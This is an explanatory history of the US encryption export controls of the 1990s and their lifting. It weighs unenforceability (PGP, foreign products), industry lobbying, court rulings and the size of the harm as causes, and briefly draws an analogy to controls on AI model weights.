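# Why US encryption export controls fell in the 1990s: unenforceability, industry pressure, the courts or a modest harm case

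## What the export controls restricted and how they were lifted

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies and governments, and the United States regulated its sale abroad much as it regulated the sale of weapons. A firm needed a licence to export an encryption product. Such export controls require government permission before a product, software or technical knowledge goes to a foreign country or person. In the 1990s, as business moved onto computer networks, companies and ordinary users came to want encryption too. Between 1996 and 2000 the Clinton administration dropped most of the limits on exporting it.

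### Keys and key length

The limits were based mostly on key length. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and an eavesdropper who lacks it can still try every possible key until one works. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, so it has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many. Going from 56 to 128 bits multiplies the number by 2⁷², or about 4.7 billion trillion.

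The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress had ordered, describes two tests that illustrate these numbers. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, found the 40-bit key to a mock order sent to the web company Netscape in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. It tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken some 2,750 years.

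In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, showed that it could break 56-bit keys as well, for less than $250,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a history of the debate written for Congress in 2001. Encryption is strong when its keys are too long for an eavesdropper, including a government, to find by trying them all, so the key length needed for strong encryption grew as computers got faster. In 1996 the National Research Council used "strong" for any encryption stronger than the 40-bit products then cleared for export. By 1998 customers expected 128 bits.

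### Two licensing systems

The US State Department controlled exports of munitions under the Arms Export Control Act, and the Commerce Department controlled exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Act. Until 1983 all encryption products counted as munitions, and most products that kept messages secret stayed in that category until 1996.

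The State Department could take as long as it liked over a munitions licence and could refuse one on grounds as general as the national interest, and no court could review its licensing decisions. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds for refusal, and was legally required to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get a comparable product from a supplier outside the United States. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) single out two features that made munitions licensing a poor fit for commerce. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a customer allowed for buying a whole computer system. The exporter also had to name the final customer, which firms selling through layers of resellers often could not do.

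The State Department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA) on which exports to license. The NSA had an interest in these decisions because it intercepts foreign communications.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the munitions rules treated disclosing encryption software or technical data to a foreign person as an export. In principle, a researcher could break the law by discussing new work at an American conference with foreigners in the room. When the State Department transferred control of a software product to the Commerce Department, it usually released only the version that a computer runs. The source code, which programmers write and read, generally stayed on the munitions list because it is easier to modify.

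The controls were looser for some products and buyers. Products built solely for banking could use keys of any length. The Commerce Department handled products that only checked a user's identity, without hiding any message. American companies could generally get licences to equip their own foreign subsidiaries.

### Weaker products at home

No law stopped Americans from using or importing encryption of any strength, or from selling it domestically. But the export rules weakened much of the encryption Americans used, because software firms earned about half their revenue abroad and did not want to make two versions of the same product. The National Research Council found that writing a second version with a different key length cost relatively little, but marketing and supporting two versions cost a lot more. Diffie and Landau add that offering a stronger version in America made foreign sales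 awkward, because customers abroad could see that they were getting the weaker one.

Netscape made two versions of its web browser. The boxed edition sold in American shops offered 128-bit encryption, but the internet edition had to stay within the export limit because foreigners could download it. Downloading was so much easier that far more Americans ended up with the weak edition. Microsoft shipped one of its Windows systems worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American buyers had to replace themselves if they wanted stronger encryption.

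Officials used this effect deliberately. The Congressional Research Service describes export control as the administration's indirect way to influence which encryption products were available at home, where it did not try to legislate. When FBI director Louis Freeh called in 1997 for mandatory access to encrypted data inside the United States, Vice President Al Gore replied that this was the FBI's view and that policy had not changed.

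### From the 40-bit agreement to the rules of 2000

The software industry won its first large concession in 1992, when the NSA agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software that used either of two named encryption methods with keys of no more than 40 bits. The National Research Council says the Software Publishers Association bargained for the industry, while Diffie and Landau say it was RSA Data Security, the company that owned the two methods. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise.

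In April 1993 the government tried a different approach, key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key so that the government can obtain it with legal authority. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip, a government-designed circuit for scrambling telephone calls. Each device would have two keys, placed in separate databases when it was made. An agency with authority for a wiretap could present its papers to both keepers, collect the keys and decode the calls. The scheme was voluntary, and few customers bought the devices. Industry disliked it, mainly because government agencies would hold the keys. The administration then proposed private key-holders instead, and in 1996 it began to say "key recovery" rather than "key escrow", partly because the older name had a bad reputation.

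On 1 October 1996, Vice President Gore tied looser export controls to key recovery. The terms are in the *Statement of the Vice President* (1996) from the Commerce Department's export office, later named the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For two years, firms could export 56-bit products after a single government review if they committed to building and selling products with key recovery. Licences would last six months, and the government would renew them only if a firm met its milestones. Products that already had key recovery faced no limit on key length. After two years, permission to export 56-bit products without key recovery would lapse.

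The same package moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, through an executive order in November and a regulation on 30 December. The move changed less than it might seem. The order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), suspended the usual duty to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, on the ground that exports could do harm even if they were. It also gave the Justice Department a vote on licensing, and the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce with the work.

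The two-year bargain ended early. On 16 September 1998, officials announced at a White House briefing that firms could export 56-bit products permanently after one review, without promising key recovery (*Press Briefing by the Vice President*, 1998). Banks, insurers, health companies and online merchants in about 45 listed countries could now buy American encryption of any strength. So could foreign subsidiaries of American firms, except in the seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. Exporting a 128-bit product without any recovery feature to a foreign manufacturer or a private individual abroad still generally required an individual licence.

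Exactly a year later the administration gave up key length as the main test. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) replaced it with a one-time technical review before sale, reports after export, and a power to review sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into effect on 14 January 2000. Except in the seven listed countries, firms could now sell encryption of any strength to private buyers, and retail products to governments as well. In July the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000) loosened the rules further for the 15 members of the European Union and eight other countries, ending the separate treatment of government buyers and letting firms ship as soon as they had filed for review. Regulations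 to that effect followed in October.

Some duties and prohibitions survived, so "lifted" is shorthand. But for nearly all private buyers abroad, key length was no longer an obstacle.

### Two endings that are easy to confuse

The failure of key escrow and the end of the export limits happened at different times, and one could have happened without the other, though popular accounts often treat them as a single defeat for the government. Export controls on encryption existed for decades before anyone proposed the Clipper chip. When the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in September 1998, it kept the general limit on stronger products for another year and could have kept it longer.

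Under the 1996 terms, a firm could export encryption of any key length if the product had key recovery. If customers had wanted such products, the key-length limits might have stopped mattering while government access survived. Escrow was in this sense the administration's condition for relaxing the controls, but in 1999 it relaxed them without that requirement. The bill it sent to Congress that September would have protected keys that people chose to leave with a third party. Peter Swire, the government's chief privacy adviser, stressed at the accompanying briefing that the bill required nobody to do so (White House (1999)).

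Evidence that escrow was unpopular or badly designed explains why one alternative to the controls failed, but it is not enough to explain why the government then gave up the controls.

### What the controls were for

The reason the government gave up encryption controls matters for current proposals to control artificial intelligence. Like encryption software, an AI model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are a file that people can copy. If encryption controls fell because nobody could enforce them, controls on AI might be no more workable, even with evidence of a worse danger. But if they fell because the danger looked tolerable, a worse danger could change the result.

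Whether the controls worked depends on what they were meant to do. One possible aim was to keep every copy of a strong encryption program from leaving the country, which is extremely hard because a single copy taken abroad can be duplicated without limit. PGP, a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules permitted, is the best-known example. A more modest aim was to keep strong encryption out of the widely sold products that most people use without thinking about it. The government had leverage over those products because a few American companies made most of them and could not easily ignore a licensing rule.

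The policy's stated purposes were closer to the modest aim. After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread and use of strong encryption, and to let the government monitor and influence what companies built. Diffie and Landau explain that ordinary use mattered so much to the NSA because interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. An encrypted message stands out when hardly anyone uses encryption, but the sorting becomes much harder if even a few per cent of the world's traffic is encrypted, however weakly.

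Enforceability is the degree to which a control keeps the controlled item from its intended targets. A rule can fail almost completely to stop a determined programmer and still work tolerably well on the market for web browsers.

The other quantity is the harm profile, meaning how likely, severe and widespread the harm is that a control should prevent, and how many people must obtain the thing before the harm occurs. Officials described more than one kind of harm. In a memorandum of November 1996, the president warned that international criminal organisations using encryption could threaten the safety of Americans (White House (1996)). One gang with one program might be enough to cause that harm. Another harm, the gradual loss of foreign intelligence, depended far more on millions of people adopting encryption. A control that lets a few copies out is therefore a poor defence against a gang,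 but may still help limit the loss of intelligence.

### Four explanations

People disagreed at the time about what caused the change. The trade news site CIOL reported in September 1999 that observers pointed to a court ruling, bills in Congress and industry lobbying ahead of the 2000 election. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, flatly denied that the administration had sacrificed security as a concession to the technology industry, and said his department had written the first draft of the new strategy.

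Four explanations are worth testing. A cause was decisive if, without it, the government would not have lifted the controls when and as it did. Each explanation therefore implies a different account of what would have happened without the cause it names.

The first explanation is that the controls lost their purpose because encryption software crossed borders despite the law. If this was the decisive reason, the government would have kept the controls had it been able to stop software from leaving the country as reliably as it stops fighter aircraft, even with the same companies complaining.

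Another explanation is commercial and political pressure. American firms said they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and their lobbying won support in Congress for the SAFE bill, which would have loosened the controls by statute. If that pressure was decisive, the government would have kept the leaky controls longer had they cost American business little.

The legal explanation rests on rulings that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules for encryption software were an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The courts were decisive only if the administration would have kept the controls if it had won that case.

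Finally, the harm from strong encryption abroad may have been too modest to justify the controls. On this view, officials could have kept an imperfect and expensive policy, and would have done so if they had believed the threat was much worse. This explanation is the hardest of the four to test because it depends on how officials would have weighed a danger they did not face.

More than one of these could be decisive if the change needed several causes at once. None would be if, for example, industry pressure and the courts would each have been enough alone. The words "when and as it did" matter because senior intelligence officials had told the National Research Council that their ability to intercept communications would inevitably decline in the long run, and they saw the controls as a way to delay this. Showing only that the controls would have ended eventually adds little to what those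 officials already accepted in 1996. An explanation has to account for why the government stopped trying to delay the decline in 1999, and why it kept some reviews and reports.

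## The case that encryption software could not be contained

The simplest explanation for the end of the controls is that encryption software had already spread beyond their reach. Stephen Walker made this case to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in October 1993 (Walker 1993). He had worked for the Defense Department for 22 years, partly at the NSA, and now ran Trusted Information Systems, a security software company. He also spoke for the Software Publishers Association (SPA). Walker argued that anyone abroad who wanted to hide messages from American intelligence could already do so at reasonable cost, and that this would get easier every year whatever the government did. He compared encryption to stealth aircraft, saying the government could order every plane to carry a reflector that showed up on radar, but drug dealers and terrorists were unlikely to fit one.

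On this view, the controls restrained only people who obeyed them. Douglas Miller, who handled government affairs for the SPA, made the same point decades later to Jarvis and Martin for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, their study of why key escrow failed. He recalled arguing that programs stronger than the rules allowed already existed around the world, so the rules did nothing for national security and only handicapped American firms.

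Diffie and Landau explain why encryption became harder to contain during the decade. The first reason they give for the government's retreat is the internet, which created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore and made it harder to keep information inside a country. They then point to a change in how people wrote software. The controls assumed that a program was a finished, packaged product from a manufacturer the government could identify and hold responsible. By the late 1990s, volunteers in many countries were writing important programs together, often with no manufacturer to license.

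### How PGP left the country

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, finished the first version of PGP in a hurry in 1991. A Senate crime bill contained a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read what their customers sent. Zimmermann explains in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that he wanted strong encryption in circulation before the government could suppress it.

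On 5 June Zimmermann sent copies of PGP to two friends, who posted it online (Zimmermann, 2001, *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*). Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for political groups, where activists all over the world could reach it. Kelly Goen posted it to bulletin boards around the United States and to a group for sharing source code on Usenet, an international message network. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only", but the label could not stop anyone abroad from copying the file.

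Programmers in other countries soon took over much of the work. According to *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2021), the volunteers released a second version in September 1992 with better encryption and support for ten foreign languages. By late 1994 very little of Zimmermann's original code remained. IDEA, the method that scrambled the text of each message, came from Switzerland and used a 128-bit key. Even if American officials had recovered every copy of the first version, engineers elsewhere had the skill and many of the parts to build another.

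Companies that tried to obey the rules could not keep their software from going abroad either. Walker's firm offered an email encryption program over the internet to users in the United States and Canada. It made visitors read a warning about the export law, and often renamed the program file so that nobody could skip the warning. It also blocked requests that clearly came from abroad, but a foreigner with an account on an American computer could still get the program. Walker asked the State Department and the NSA to approve the arrangement, never got a definite answer, and opened the service in June 1993. Shops sold encryption software with a label telling buyers not to take it abroad, but had no duty to check who the buyers were.

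### The investigation of Zimmermann

In 1993 the US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into the PGP leak, two months before the White House announced the Clipper chip. Jarvis and Martin think officials may have encouraged the investigation to clear an obstacle to key escrow, but their only evidence is the timing. A federal grand jury in San Jose then examined the case for more than a year. Zimmermann wrote during the investigation that it might have helped PGP spread, because the press took up his story and the program gained a "forbidden" appeal.

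The government closed the case on 11 January 1996. The US attorney declined to prosecute anyone over the 1991 posting, according to *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), an IEEE newsletter report. Prosecutors gave no reason. McCullagh's *Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996) relayed a warning from William Keane, the assistant US attorney in charge, against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export". Keane also emphasised that the law had not changed, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

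Diffie and Landau suspect that prosecutors gave up because MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which made a prosecution over the electronic version look absurd. They may be right, but prosecutors would also have struggled to prove that Zimmermann or Goen meant to send PGP abroad. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet, and his lawyer said that he had given it to friends and never intentionally exported it. Goen had marked the Usenet posting for Americans only.

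The decision therefore should not be read as an admission that the law was unenforceable. Still, the best-known leak of the decade went unpunished after three years of investigation, and a conviction would not have retrieved the copies already distributed.

### Source code on paper

The MIT Press book, *PGP Source Code and Internals*, came out in 1995 and consisted almost entirely of computer code, in a typeface designed for easy scanning. Zimmermann explained the plan in the preface. The State Department had already approved the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier that included working source code. Zimmermann expected officials to find it politically difficult to ban a book that anyone could read in a library. He therefore printed his program and applied for the same approval, knowing that a reader abroad could scan the pages back into a computer.

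Officials never tested in court whether they could block the export of printed source code. But they refused to let Phil Karn, an engineer, export the code from Schneier's textbook on a diskette, and Karn sued. According to Jarvis and Martin, the book had sold about 15,000 copies when Karn made the request in 1994, more than 1,500 of them overseas. Foreign readers could therefore already type in the code from the page.

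The Commerce Department kept this distinction when it took over licensing, and its regulations explicitly exempted printed source code. By then Zimmermann had a company, PGP Inc., which cited the exemption in a licence that the OpenBSD Handbook reproduces.

PGP Inc. used the exemption on a large scale in 1997, when it published the source code of PGP 5 in 12 volumes totaling 6,000 pages. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian privacy activist, and other volunteers bought the books, took them to Norway and began scanning them, as The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that summer. Schumacher said that the company had no part in the project and that everything about it was legal.

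Someone had already put an electronic copy of PGP 5 on a server in the Netherlands, presumably taken from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose download page tried to block foreign visitors. The scanning was therefore not needed to get the program to Europe, but it let businesses and universities there use PGP 5 without relying on smuggled software. For these users, the ban on electronic export meant a delay of weeks and a lot of tedious work.

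### Software that nobody had to export

Foreign programmers often did not need to scan in an American program because they could write their own. The United States had published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method with a 56-bit key that it adopted for government use in 1977, and programmers around the world soon wrote their own versions.

Walker's firm took advantage of this when the rules prevented it from selling its email program to the British Ministry of Defence. Its London office hired British scientists to write a new program from the same international specifications, using encryption methods already available in Britain. Walker believed that he could legally import the result into the United States, although he could not have exported the original to Britain. In *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, the export lawyers Altman and McGlone identify this as an inherent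 limitation of American licensing, which could not reach products developed abroad.

Open-source software made such work far easier. Most companies kept their source code secret, so a foreign customer who received an operating system without encryption could not readily add it. Open-source developers made theirs freely available, so if Americans left encryption out of the exported version, as the law required, programmers elsewhere could add it and distribute the result. Diffie and Landau consider this immeasurably easier than adding encryption to a proprietary system, and think the export controls had little influence on it.

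They do not name a program that foreigners completed in this way, but Altman and McGlone mention one that fits the pattern. In 1996 the Apache Group, which they place in Britain, was advertising open-source web server software with 128-bit encryption and boasting that American companies could not match it.

Published source code also put the government in an awkward legal position. Companies had long accepted that the government could restrict secret technical documents, such as an aircraft's maintenance manual, even though these were printed matter. Secret source code could be treated the same way, but code that anyone could read on a website looked much more like a publication. Diffie and Landau report that few people who posted encryption code applied for licences, and that the government's authority to demand them was doubtful. Most researchers ignored the rules, though one of them, Daniel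 Bernstein, sued.

Diffie and Landau's argument explains why containment became harder in the later 1990s better than the example of PGP does. PGP was one program with one purpose. Once businesses began to rely on open-source operating systems and servers, programmers abroad could add strong encryption to products that people used for other reasons, which was what the controls were meant to delay. But Diffie and Landau do not measure how much encryption reached users this way before 1999.

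### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls tried to settle the argument by counting encryption products. In May 1993 the SPA commissioned a survey of products that encrypted text, files and data. The researchers searched trade journals, product literature and industry surveys, and asked internet users for information. By June they had listed 143 foreign products and 133 American ones, according to Jarvis and Martin. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, and 15 counted as mass-market software.

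By October, Walker was reporting 264 foreign products from 21 countries, including 86 from Britain. Of the 264, 123 used DES. The count had about doubled in four months because the researchers were still finding products that already existed, so the early totals are a poor guide to how fast the market was growing.

Walker's team also placed test orders with six suppliers in Britain, Denmark, Germany, Israel and Russia. All the products arrived in the United States within days, and one German product came the next day from a distributor in Connecticut. Walker judged the DES products first-rate. The test was good evidence that allied governments did little to stop sales to America, but weaker evidence about sales to the rest of the world. Walker partly acknowledged this when he called his account of those countries' rules a conjecture.

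Officials met the SPA team in July 1993 and seemed satisfied with its method. Later that month a government representative said that the existence of foreign products was not enough and asked for evidence of their effect on the market. Walker objected that the Commerce Department required no such proof when it assessed the foreign availability of other goods. His complaint about the department's consistency was fair, but we need the evidence the official requested to judge whether the controls were slowing the spread of encryption, because a product can appear in a catalogue and have hardly any users.

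The government's own study came closer to providing it. According to *PRD/NSC 48*, a page in the Federation of American Scientists' archive of presidential directives, the national security adviser ordered the study in late 1994. The Commerce Department and the NSA completed it in July 1995 and released a censored version on 11 January 1996, the same day prosecutors closed the Zimmermann case.

The NSA obtained 28 encryption programs from 22 foreign producers in 10 countries. Supposedly, 21 used DES, and the other seven used their makers' own methods. The government kept the detailed test results secret and said publicly only that some products were less secure than their makers advertised. Banisar (1996) circulated the executive summary in *Commerce Report on Crypto Availability* on behalf of a privacy group that was suing for the full text.

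Its most useful finding was that foreign competition differed between two kinds of software. Specialist security products faced serious foreign competition, mainly from Western Europe, and buyers usually ordered them directly from the manufacturer. But about 75 per cent of the general-purpose programs on sale in foreign markets, such as word processors and databases, were American, and so was every general-purpose program with encryption that the Commerce Department could find. The two agencies concluded that export controls, in the United States and in other major producing countries, were slowing the growth of the international encryption market.

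That conclusion supports the view that the controls worked, though it came from agencies that helped to run them. Altman and McGlone report that American firms held their lead partly because they had reached the market first. They add that critics said the study paid too little attention to how quickly that lead might disappear if foreign firms offered strong encryption before American firms could.

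The largest count of foreign encryption products appeared in June 1999, three months before the September announcement. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University report, listed 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 of them used methods stronger than DES. The researchers found most of the new entries by searching the web, but also posted requests to mailing lists and consulted trade publications.

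The 1999 survey continued the SPA's. Walker's company had kept the SPA survey going until December 1997, when the total was 656 foreign and 963 American products, and Hoffman and colleagues then updated the foreign part. The two surveys are therefore not independent. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 work, and two of the five authors worked for an American security company.

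Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. They based this on products the company had bought or downloaded over several years, but published no systematic test. The difference from the NSA's verdict matters because a long key does not make a badly written program secure. If the program chooses its keys predictably, for example, an eavesdropper may not need to try them all. Because the NSA's results were classified, outsiders could not tell how many of the 805 products would have resisted the agency.

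Even if many of the products were bad, the surveys show that a determined buyer in 1999 could get strong encryption without an American supplier. They do not show how many people had done so.

### Why PGP worried the NSA so little

Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency had never expected to stop everyone. It knew that criminals, terrorists and Zimmermann could all write their own encryption. According to Baker, the NSA would gladly have accepted a guarantee that no company making more than $10 million a year would ever try to write an encryption program. The agency believed smaller developers would make mistakes it could exploit.

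Others who followed the policy closely also thought PGP mattered little. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's interagency committee on encryption, remembered it as background noise and said commercial products were the greater threat to intelligence. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, said PGP was far too hard for an average person to use and had no effect on the key-escrow policy. Opponents of the government agreed that it was hard to use. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said only a technical expert could use it.

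These recollections should be treated with some caution. Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people, and only a little over a fifth agreed to an interview. Those who agreed spoke in early 2021, more than two decades after the events, and were explaining why key escrow failed, not why the export controls ended. Officials also have a reason to remember an embarrassing leak as unimportant. But Baker's account matches what officials told the National Research Council in the mid-1990s about wanting to delay the widespread use of encryption. It also explains why the government kept the controls for years after PGP had spread around the world.

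PGP gave reason to doubt the NSA's confidence. Zimmermann published its source code so that other people could look for errors, and a well-tested open-source program could spare many small developers from writing their own encryption. PGP was also becoming easier to use. The 1997 version had a graphical interface for Windows and Macintosh and worked with popular email programs. Baker himself said people at the NSA saw PGP as "the beginning", though they did not expect it to become dangerous on its own.

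### Weak encryption in ordinary products

Diffie and Landau spent years opposing the controls, which gives weight to their verdict that the policy was "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption. They wrote in August 2000 that encryption still protected only a minuscule share of the world's communications. They attributed this only partly to export rules. Building encryption into a communication system was technically hard and required heavy spending before enough people had compatible products to make it useful. The controls added to these difficulties by discouraging the companies best placed to overcome them.

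When a browser connects to a secure website, the two must use an encryption method that both support. A foreign bank could install a server with 128-bit encryption and still get only 40-bit connections with many of its customers, because they had the export edition of an American browser. To strengthen those connections, someone had to change the software on the customers' computers as well.

Some foreign firms sold ways around the export limit. Baltimore Technologies, based in London, sold a product that diverted a browser's traffic through a separate program with 128-bit encryption. Brokat, a German company, offered a similar secure channel for internet banking, and more than 100 financial firms used its main product by 1999, according to Hoffman and colleagues. A bank that cared about security could therefore get round the limit, but it had to buy extra software to do it. Most websites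 had much less reason than a bank to do the same.

Walker's firm made a 40-bit edition of its email program and quickly obtained export approval, but could not find one customer for it in any country. Walker (1994) told the Senate that nobody inside or outside the United States would want keys so short. That was a reasonable prediction about people shopping for an encryption program. But the controls worked best on people who were not looking for encryption. Huge numbers of people accepted 40-bit encryption in their browsers because they had chosen the browser for other reasons. The Commerce Department and the NSA had noticed that buyers of general-purpose software were often unaware of its encryption features.

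Two attacks discovered in 2015 showed how deeply the export rules had shaped internet software. In the 1990s, engineers had built export methods into the system that browsers and websites use for secure connections so that they could legally serve foreign customers. These methods included public-key encryption with keys of no more than 512 bits. Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key without prior contact, but its keys must be much longer than ordinary ones because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possible key. By 2015, an attacker could rent enough computing power to break a 512-bit key in hours.

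The export methods were still available 15 years after the law ended because many website operators had never switched them off. In the FREAK attack, which researchers at INRIA and Microsoft disclosed that March, an eavesdropper altered the opening messages of a connection so that the server offered an export-grade key. A bug made several major browsers accept the key even though they had not asked for it. The eavesdropper could then break the key and read the traffic. The Logjam attack, disclosed in May, forced a similar downgrade in a different method of agreeing on keys. About 8 per cent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable to it at the time.

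The vulnerable code that both attacks exploited existed because American companies had obeyed the export rules in products distributed worldwide. PGP had no comparable effect on the software that most people used. However, neither attack shows how many people relied on weak encryption in the 1990s.

### What had failed by 1999

Export controls had failed to keep every copy of strong encryption inside the United States years before the government changed its policy. PGP was enough to defeat that aim in 1991, and by 1993 foreign companies were selling DES products by mail. By the middle of the decade, officials had no good reason to expect the controls to keep encryption from a capable criminal gang.

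The failure to contain encryption software cannot explain when the controls fell. The government kept them for eight years after PGP's release. In 1996, when PGP was freely available abroad and the Zimmermann case was closed, it still made key recovery a condition of exporting 56-bit products.

The more modest aim of keeping strong encryption out of ordinary products was failing in 1999 but had not yet failed. The number of known foreign products rose from 656 to 805 in the 17 months to May 1999, or about 16 per cent a year. Some of that growth came from better searching, and only about a fifth of the products used methods stronger than DES. A rise of this size suggests that containment was eroding over several years rather than collapsing suddenly in the summer before the September announcement.

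The mix of foreign encryption products was changing faster than their total number. Most new foreign products were software, and most were for protecting communications, especially email and private company networks. Engineers from many countries were also writing a common standard for encrypting internet traffic that any manufacturer could follow. If these trends had continued, foreign firms and open-source programmers would have supplied more and more of the strong encryption that American companies could not export. Diffie and Landau think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years and attribute its end to changes in computing and communications during the 1990s.

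In September 1999, though, the United States could still have delayed the spread of strong encryption further by holding the large American vendors to the old limits. Leaks had made that delay shorter and less valuable, and had given the vendors a better argument for lifting the limits. When prosecutors dropped the Zimmermann case in 1996, The Independent predicted that the wide availability of PGP would make it hard to refuse American companies that wanted to compete with foreign sellers of similar software. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, told Jarvis and Martin that President Clinton understood the "argument of inevitability" when they met in late 1997. The controls on 128-bit products still remained for almost two more years.

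## The case that lost sales and industry lobbying decided the matter

American technology companies complained throughout the 1990s that export controls were costing them sales. PGP had leaked abroad in 1991, but the commercial cost of the controls grew mostly in the second half of the decade, as business moved onto the internet. Lost sales are therefore more likely than leaked software to explain why the controls lasted until 1999 and then ended.

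### How the controls cost sales

Even companies that did not specialise in encryption could lose business under the export rules if their foreign customers wanted it included in other products. This mattered to American software firms, which earned about half their revenue abroad.

In September 1998, the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption found that for many kinds of software, business customers had encryption on a checklist and would not buy a product without it. The subcommittee was an advisory body of about 30 people from exporters, manufacturers, privacy groups and law enforcement. Its findings appear in *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), the Senate Commerce Committee's published record of a June 1999 hearing.

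The subcommittee's main example was Brokat, a German internet-banking company that had barely existed four years earlier. Brokat got its start by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and by then it had half the European market for internet banking. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. If the export rules made Brokat's start possible, they cost American firms far more than encryption sales.

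Slow licensing also lost sales. Foreign companies inviting bids might allow only 30 days, and often wanted assurance that the seller would get an export licence. In 1995 the State Department approved routine applications in less than a week on average. After the Commerce Department took over, the FBI and the NSA each reviewed applications, and often took 90 days. German exporters might wait just as long, but they knew they would get the licence and could promise delivery.

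The subcommittee also thought that the government's promotion of key recovery had damaged the reputation of American products. Foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. The claim was false, perhaps deliberately so, but the subcommittee blamed Washington for making it plausible.

Some American companies responded by working with foreign suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, announced in March 1998 that a Swiss firm had written a version of PGP from a published book. A Dutch firm sold that version. The subcommittee considered such partnerships legally risky but not unlawful in themselves, and said the partnerships were building up encryption skills in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel.

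The Commerce Department disputed how much business the controls were costing. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, which covers 1998, says foreign competition did not seriously threaten American dominance of the market. In that fiscal year the bureau approved 1,575 licence applications worth about $2 billion and denied only 13, worth about $2 million. It returned another 165, worth about $378 million, without a decision.

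The small number of licence denials is weak evidence that the controls lost American companies few sales. A company had little reason to apply for a licence it expected the government to refuse, and a customer who would not wait might buy elsewhere before anyone applied. The bureau said that American encryption was generally better than foreign encryption, but admitted that few customers checked. Customers chose by price, features and advertised strength, so a foreign firm could win a sale with a longer key even if its product was worse.

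The subcommittee was more careful than many lobbyists, calling the controls a serious factor in the success of security companies but not the only one. Many foreign firms would prefer a supplier in their own country even without the controls, and many computer users would not bother with serious security until a lack of encryption had caused major losses.

### Estimates of the loss

In the spring of 1998, Erik Olbeter and Christopher Hamilton of the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, estimated that existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The estimate, from their study *Finding the Key*, was widely quoted. According to the Congressional Research Service, it included lost sales of encryption products, slower growth in industries that depended on encryption, savings that companies would miss by using the internet and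 private networks less, and indirect effects on the rest of the economy.

Lost exports were therefore only part of the total. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) gives the example of a company that avoids a cheaper network because it worries about security. FreedomWorks' advocacy paper *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy* cites the institute's estimate that the policy would cost consumers $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion in 1999 alone.

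Such figures depended heavily on their assumptions. McCullagh's *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (1998), a forwarded news item, reports that a key-escrow system would have raised the institute's upper estimate from $96 billion to $140 billion. The increase comes to almost $9 billion a year over five years, whereas the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that compulsory escrow would cost consumers between $200 million and $2 billion a year. The two organizations may have counted different things, but a member of Congress had no easy way to tell which estimate was more accurate.

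The institute had also assumed that the policy would not change, but the administration relaxed it that September. In May 1999 Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, still cited large figures, from recent studies that put the cost at $60 billion to $90 billion and 200,000 jobs over the next few years. Her statement is in *The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999), the House Commerce Committee's record of a hearing on the bill.

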